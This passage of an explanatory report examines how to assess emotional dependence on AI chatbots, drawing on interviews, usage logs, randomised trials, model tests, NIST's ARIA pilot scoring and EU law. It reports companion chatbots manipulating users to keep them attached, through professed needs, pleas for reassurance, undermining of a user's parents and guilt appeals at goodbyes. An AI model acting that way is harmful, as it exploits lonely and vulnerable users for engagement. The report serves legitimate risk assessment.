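Adults already describe something like the children's grief. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), users of companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, had grown used to a certain kind of affection and were hurt when the chatbot's behaviour changed. Participants also expressed dependence after confiding a problem and receiving comfort. One felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

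Other users, interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), said their chatbots kept them attached by professing needs of their own and presenting the relationship as irreplaceable. One companion constantly asked its user to reassure it of her love. Another suggested that a user's parents, who did not support her going to a concert, might not understand how much it meant to her. An assessor can use these accounts to decide which features to examine. They cannot show how common dependence is, since the participants already had AI companions, or whether the chatbot caused it, since some people may have turned to a companion because they were lonely.

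A survey of the general population gives a better idea of how many people could be affected. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed a sample of 2,028 British adults matched to the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of them used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, so an assessor who studied only companion apps would miss most of this use. But these figures measure use, and someone who asks a chatbot for comfort every day may not be dependent on it.

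### What usage logs add

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used 25 classifiers to look for signs of emotional use in real ChatGPT conversations (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). Each classifier has a language model answer a question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user "honey" or "sweetie". The researchers ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without reading them.

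They looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users rarely triggered most of the classifiers. But emotional signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and a few users showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would have hidden this small group.

Phang and colleagues also surveyed 4,076 users, some heavy users and others chosen at random. The two groups gave similar answers, although in the logs heavy users triggered some classifiers more than twice as often. The survey may have missed part of the difference because users could ignore it and it appeared only on the ChatGPT website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones. The researchers could compare answers with logs for about 400 people. Among them, those who considered ChatGPT a friend also triggered the classifiers more often, which is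 evidence that both methods measured something real.

Logs are also the only practical way to count rare behavior among hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The newsletter Platformer calculated that this is about 1.2 million people, based on more than 800 million weekly users. A random survey of 1,000 users would include one or two of them.

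Estimates of such rare signs are very sensitive to errors. Suppose that 1,500 in every million users are attached in this sense, and that a classifier finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 1,350 attached users and 9,985 others. The estimate would be 1.1% instead of 0.15%, and only about one flagged user in eight would be attached. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others, the estimate would be 0.23%. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably, and that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases.

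### What trials add

Logs show who behaves in a certain way but seldom why. In ordinary use of ChatGPT, voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers for emotional signs three to ten times as often as written ones did. But when researchers assigned people to voice or text at random, the chatbot's own messages triggered the classifiers more often in text. So the pattern in the logs probably had a lot to do with who chose to speak to ChatGPT and what they spoke about.

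That experiment was the trial OpenAI and MIT ran together, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three tasks (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice), making nine groups. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished.

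People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports this as the main result and says voice mode made no difference, but in the published results, people who used either of the two voices were slightly less dependent than people who used text for the same amount of time. This advantage shrank with heavier use.

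The trial has several weaknesses as evidence about dependence:

- The researchers assigned the version and the task, but participants decided how long to chat. Heavy use may have caused dependence, or people who were becoming dependent may have chatted more.
- Every participant had a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain this.
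- The first measurement of dependence came after a week of use, so any dependence that formed in the first week counted as part of the starting level.
- People with the engaging voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing people with equal minutes leaves out any harm the voice did by keeping them talking.
- Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day.

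The easiest limitation to correct is the lack of a comparison group that doesn't use a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games.

Kirk and colleagues corrected a different weakness by controlling how warmly the chatbot behaved. They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", or inclined to joke, claim feelings and show interest in the user. The setting ran from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). The 2,028 adults from their survey each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people each had only one conversation.

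| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

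The warm versions thus made people more attached but did not measurably improve their health. This is much stronger evidence about cause than the link between heavy use and dependence in the OpenAI trial, because people were randomly assigned a warm chatbot. The effects on attachment were largest at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off.

For 23% of participants, sadness at parting from the chatbot grew while their liking for it fell. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign that dependency is forming, and calculate that one more person would show it for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. But the pattern may not indicate dependency, because sadness rose mainly in the last week, when everybody was about to lose the chatbot, and a few weekly ratings cannot establish that someone has a lasting problem.

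Trials also assign people to conversations they might not have wanted. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) concludes that support is better only for people who choose it, although it shifts preferences even among those who don't. A trial that assigns everyone to talk about their feelings may therefore understate the benefit to people who seek help.

### What tests and incident records add

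Testers can examine a chatbot's behaviour before any user becomes attached to it. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score how relationship-seeking the replies were. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. On the scale used in the trial, the median model of 2025 was at 0.28, not far from the 0.5 that had produced the strongest attachment. The test cannot show that warmth affects people, so it is more useful alongside the trial. It adds a measure of how warm commercial chatbots are, which the trial could not provide.

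Testers can also look for a specific tactic. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit that found five of six major companion apps responded to a goodbye with manipulation, such as appeals to guilt. Interviews had pointed to similar behaviour, but the audit showed how many of the apps did it.

OpenAI tested its own models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance. An updated version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of reply in 97% of them, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI chose hard cases on purpose, so neither figure is a success rate for ordinary use. It is also uncertain which replies are desirable, since clinicians who rated replies to sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Most importantly, the test measures the replies and not their effect on users, who could receive only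 acceptable replies and still stop seeing friends.

Incident records cover severe outcomes that researchers must not cause in a trial. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, then restored it for paying customers within days after users complained, some of them grieving the loss of a companion. The second case closely resembles the story of the discontinued toy.

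A lawsuit is an allegation, and a handful of cases can't show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) write in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that incident reports usually lack detail about how a risk led to harm and who was harmed. A regulator can still learn from a single well-documented case that a harm is possible, and can demand the conversation logs.

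### NIST's ARIA pilot

The American standards institute NIST tried to combine several of these sources in one procedure, called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Five organisations submitted seven AI applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. NIST calls its test tasks "scenarios", but they are not stories about the future. There were three:

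- **TV Spoilers:** The application discusses a television series without giving away the plot. The spoilers stand in for private or dangerous information.
- **Meal Planner:** It suggests meals that respect the user's diet. The task stands in for risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
- **Pathfinder:** It helps to plan a trip. The task stands in for the risk that a model confidently states falsehoods.

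NIST examined the applications at three levels. In model testing, it sent each application a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used the application as they normally might, for example to plan a meal they wanted to eat. Red teamers and field testers then filled in questionnaires. Field testers reported, among other things, how helpful, accurate and complete the information was, and whether the application had revealed spoilers.

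Seven trained annotators also read the conversations and answered questions about them. NIST (2025) reports 1,582 annotations across 508 dialogues. The annotators could not always tell whether a rule had been broken. In one set of 964 annotations, they found a broken rule in 185 cases, found none in 445, and could not decide in 111. In the remaining 223, an earlier answer had left the question open.

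### Rebuilding one ARIA score

NIST converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more risk, and combined them in what it calls a measurement tree. The individual answers are at the bottom, the overall score is at the top, and each level summarises the one below. The published scores are enough to reconstruct the tree for Application B, which performed the TV task.

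| Testing level | Annotators | Testers | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 2.29 | none | 2.29 |
| Red teaming | 3.75 | 3.34 | 3.55 |
| Field testing | 3.58 | 5.00 | 4.29 |
| Overall | | | 4.29 |

The field-testing score takes three steps:

1. Annotators scored seven items at 2.29, 1.67, 3.26, 4.11, 3.06, 3.28 and 7.42. The mean is 3.58.
2. Field testers scored five items: 5.00 for helpfulness, 1.67 for accuracy, 5.00 for completeness, 5.00 for satisfaction and 0.0 for spoilers. The median is 5.00.
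3. The mean of 3.58 and 5.00 is 4.29.

The overall score is the highest of the three level scores, which is again 4.29.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) states that the tree uses medians "for field testing only". The published scores show that this applies only to the field testers' own answers, since the annotators' median for field testing would have been 3.26, not the published 3.58. With this reading, the same steps reproduce the published scores of Applications A and C to within rounding.

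NIST's use of a median matters a great deal here. In the published scores, users saw more risk in Application B than annotators did, 5.00 against 3.58. If NIST had taken the mean of the same five items, the users' score would have been 3.33, slightly below the annotators'. The field-testing score would have dropped to 3.46, and red teaming would have set the overall score at 3.55. Someone reading only the overall score would then have concluded that the main problem was deliberate attacks rather than everyday use.

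Users and annotators also disagreed about the central risk, but in the opposite direction. The testers' score for spoilers was 0.0, while annotators scored broken rules in the same field tests at 3.26. Part of the gap may come from the questions, because an application also broke the rules by withholding information it was allowed to give. But users are also badly placed to notice spoilers, since someone who has not seen the series may not realise that a remark gives away the ending. In that case, annotators can judge spoilers better than users can, although users are still better able to judge whether the answers satisfied them.

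A median can also hide a rare but severe answer. Suppose 19 people, the number of field testers in the pilot, rate whether an application revealed anything forbidden, from 0 (strongly deny) to 10 (strongly affirm). If 18 answer 0 and one answers 10, the median is 0. It would still be 0 if nine answered 10. The mean would rise from 0.5 to 4.7, so an evaluator could use it to detect a widespread problem but not a single serious one. If the leak were a stranger's medical record, one report would be enough to require an investigation. An evaluator should therefore list the worst answers next to any average and read the conversations behind them.

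Application C, a meal planner, had the widest gap. Annotators scored its replies to the fixed prompts at 6.30, while field testers gave it 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators spotted, that the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the script may not resemble real use. The script had only eight prompts, including requests that mentioned a nut allergy and coeliac disease. The overall score was again the maximum, 6.30, so these eight prompts determined it. A score based on so few prompts is defensible as a warning, since a wrong recipe could make someone seriously ill, but it is weak evidence of how often users would receive one.

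The pilot could not have detected emotional dependence, because the testers used each application only for a short task. Schwartz and colleagues planned to start with risks that evaluators can observe directly in users' interactions and to consider wider effects, such as those on the workforce, later. NIST has since moved on to more general guidance. *Human-Centered SI* lists ARIA as completed, mentions a manual for planning similar evaluations, which NIST dates to September 2026, and describes a draft framework that lets organisations put together their own tests.

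### One score or several

A single score helps an official who has fifty applications to review and cannot read fifty files of interviews. A fixed formula also makes it harder for a company to emphasise whichever evidence favours its product. A measurement tree lets readers trace a score back to the answers behind it, which can reveal the effect of the median in Application B.

Even so, Mark Przybocki of NIST says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often insufficient for systems this complex. Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the pilot scores to rank models, partly because the scores include no measure of uncertainty. The maximum rule can also keep an improvement from changing the overall score. Application B would still have scored 4.29 overall if its developers had prevented every successful attack in red teaming.

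It is harder to justify merging very different kinds of evidence. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) proposes multiplying a system's risk by a number between 0 and 2, which is lower when the technology, its operators and the organisation work together well. The proposal rightly brings training and safety culture into the calculation. But a value of 1.4 could result from untrained staff or an opaque system, which need different remedies, and whoever chooses the number can raise or lower every risk at once.

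The evidence on emotional dependence is more useful side by side, because no sensible formula could combine 0.15% of weekly users, six points of sadness, a 97% test score and a lawsuit. A company deciding whether to make its chatbot warmer can learn from the trial that warmth increases attachment, from the logs how many users already show signs of it, and from interviews and incident records what a bad outcome looks like. None of these sources gives the probability of a severe outcome, so a company that needs one has to get it from an expert panel.

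An assessor can sensibly merge measurements of the same thing in the same units, such as counts of pet names from two classifiers. For anything else, the assessor should list each source separately and decide in advance which one to rely on for each question.

### When sources conflict

Sources often conflict, and averaging their results is rarely right. The first step is to check whether they measured the same thing. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, among people with equal use, those who discussed personal topics became slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics. In the British trial, people who discussed emotional topics came to rely on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, by 8.6 points out of 100.

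Much of this conflict comes from differences between the trials, so both can be right. Kirk and colleagues counted it as reliance if people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions or acted on its advice. Someone who has spent a month debating policy has little reason to do either. Fang and colleagues measured distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. The closest measure in Kirk and colleagues' British trial is sadness when conversations end, which they do not list among the measures that emotional topics increased. The trials also used different comparison groups and models.

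If the sources did measure the same thing, the assessor should ask which of them could have detected the harm. An annotator's finding of a spoiler is not refuted by users who report none. A lack of recorded incidents does not refute a trial either, because a slight loss of contact with friends would never be reported to an incident database. Users' reports of distress outweigh a good test score, because the test covers only the chatbot's side of the conversation.

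Resolving some conflicts between sources requires new evidence. If a survey finds little dependence but there are signs of a lot in the logs, the company can invite a random sample of flagged and unflagged users to an interview, with their consent, to see which source was more accurate. This costs far less than another large survey.

Sometimes a decision cannot wait for more evidence, and the assessor has to compare the harm of acting on a false alarm with the harm of ignoring a real one. A reminder to take a break does little harm and is easy to remove, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. Withdrawing a model needs stronger evidence because it can distress the people it is meant to protect.

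### Where the methods enter EU law

Three EU instruments create openings for scenarios and surveys, though none of them prescribes a particular method such as SSE.

| Instrument | Who has to act | What they have to assess | Role of scenarios and surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) | Systemic risks from their services, every year and before launching critical features | The preamble mentions surveys, focus groups and round tables |
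| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | Effects of a high-risk AI system on fundamental rights, before first use | The preamble suggests involving affected groups |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models who have signed it | Systemic risks from their models | Scenarios are a commitment; surveys are one option among several |

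The Digital Services Act describes systemic risk by listing four groups of risks: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and security; and harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. Emotional dependence fits the last group. The duty applies to a chatbot only once the Commission has designated the service, even if many people already use it.

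Under the AI Act, an organisation that has to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, what harm it could do them, who will supervise it and what will happen if something goes wrong. Scenario writing is well suited to identifying possible harms, and a survey of the people affected can test the results. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for this class of high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest, so organisations need to check which date applies to them. Most private companies that offer a companion chatbot would not have to carry out this assessment.

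The code of practice, published in July 2025, goes furthest, covering nearly the whole range of evidence in this section. Signatories commit to developing scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. They also evaluate their models, monitor them after release, and gather evidence from outside the model. The methods the code lists for gathering this outside evidence include incident databases, forecasting, expert panels, and lay interviews, surveys, community consultations or other participatory research. But companies can choose which of the listed methods to use, and can pick literature reviews and web searches instead of talking to anybody. Signing is voluntary, although the AI Act itself obliges developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

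The scenarios in the code also serve a narrower purpose than laypeople's stories. A developer typically needs a path from a model's capability to a disaster, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, so that engineers know what to test. The code doesn't prevent developers from also asking nurses or teenagers for stories. Dependence is not one of the four risks every signatory must examine, so a developer would first have to identify it as a systemic risk.

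### How regulators and companies have used such evidence

The European Commission has already used the Digital Services Act against a product that might be addictive. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand, including the risk of addiction among children, so it did not have to wait for proof of harm. TikTok withdrew the reward programme and promised not to bring it back, and the Commission made that promise legally binding in August 2024.

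In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's main app also broke the law through addictive design. Among other things, it criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use that appear in usage logs, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. A company that leaves relevant logs out of its assessment can therefore expect a regulator to question the omission.

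After its study with MIT and further work with clinicians, OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would voluntarily add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Survey answers, logs and a trial thus led to a test that the company can repeat before every release. But the company also wrote the definitions, ran the classifiers and graded its own progress, so outsiders would need access to the data to check it.

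The Dutch government commissioned researchers at Utrecht University to develop a rights assessment for algorithms, in which a team of officials, lawyers and technical staff works through a set of questions together. Dutch public bodies have tried it in 15 cases. The discussion can expose disagreements between lawyers and programmers before the system is in use, but it does not by itself include the people the algorithm will make decisions about.

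### When participation becomes a formality

In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as tokenism if officials heard citizens but gave no assurance that this would change anything. Critics make the same charge against AI assessments. A coalition of civil society groups that reviewed the first risk reports under the Digital Services Act complained in 2025 about a lack of meaningful consultation. The legal wording makes this easy, since the preambles refer to involving people "where appropriate" and participation is one option in the code. Kieslich and colleagues call on companies and policymakers to go beyond compliance and checklists and to accept responsibility for impacts that are still unknown. They also want such methods to be mandatory because they doubt that goodwill will be enough.

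Like any other consultation, scenario writing can be misused as a formality. A company could collect 100 excellent stories about its chatbot after it has fixed the launch date, report that it "engaged with stakeholders" and change nothing.

An auditor can detect much of this from documents. The dates show whether people could still influence the design when the company consulted them. A log of decisions shows whether the harms participants raised led to a new test, a changed feature or a refusal with reasons. The auditor can also ask a few participants whether the published summary matches what they said. A genuine consultation may change nothing because participants confirmed what the company already knew, but the company should then be able to point to the measures it had already taken.

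Stricter duties would also burden the groups consulted. If every company had to consult affected groups about every system, the same few patient organisations and tenants' associations would receive hundreds of requests, mostly for unpaid work. Regulators could reduce this burden by having several companies pay for one shared study of a common risk, such as dependence on companion chatbots, and requiring each company to explain publicly how it responded to the results.
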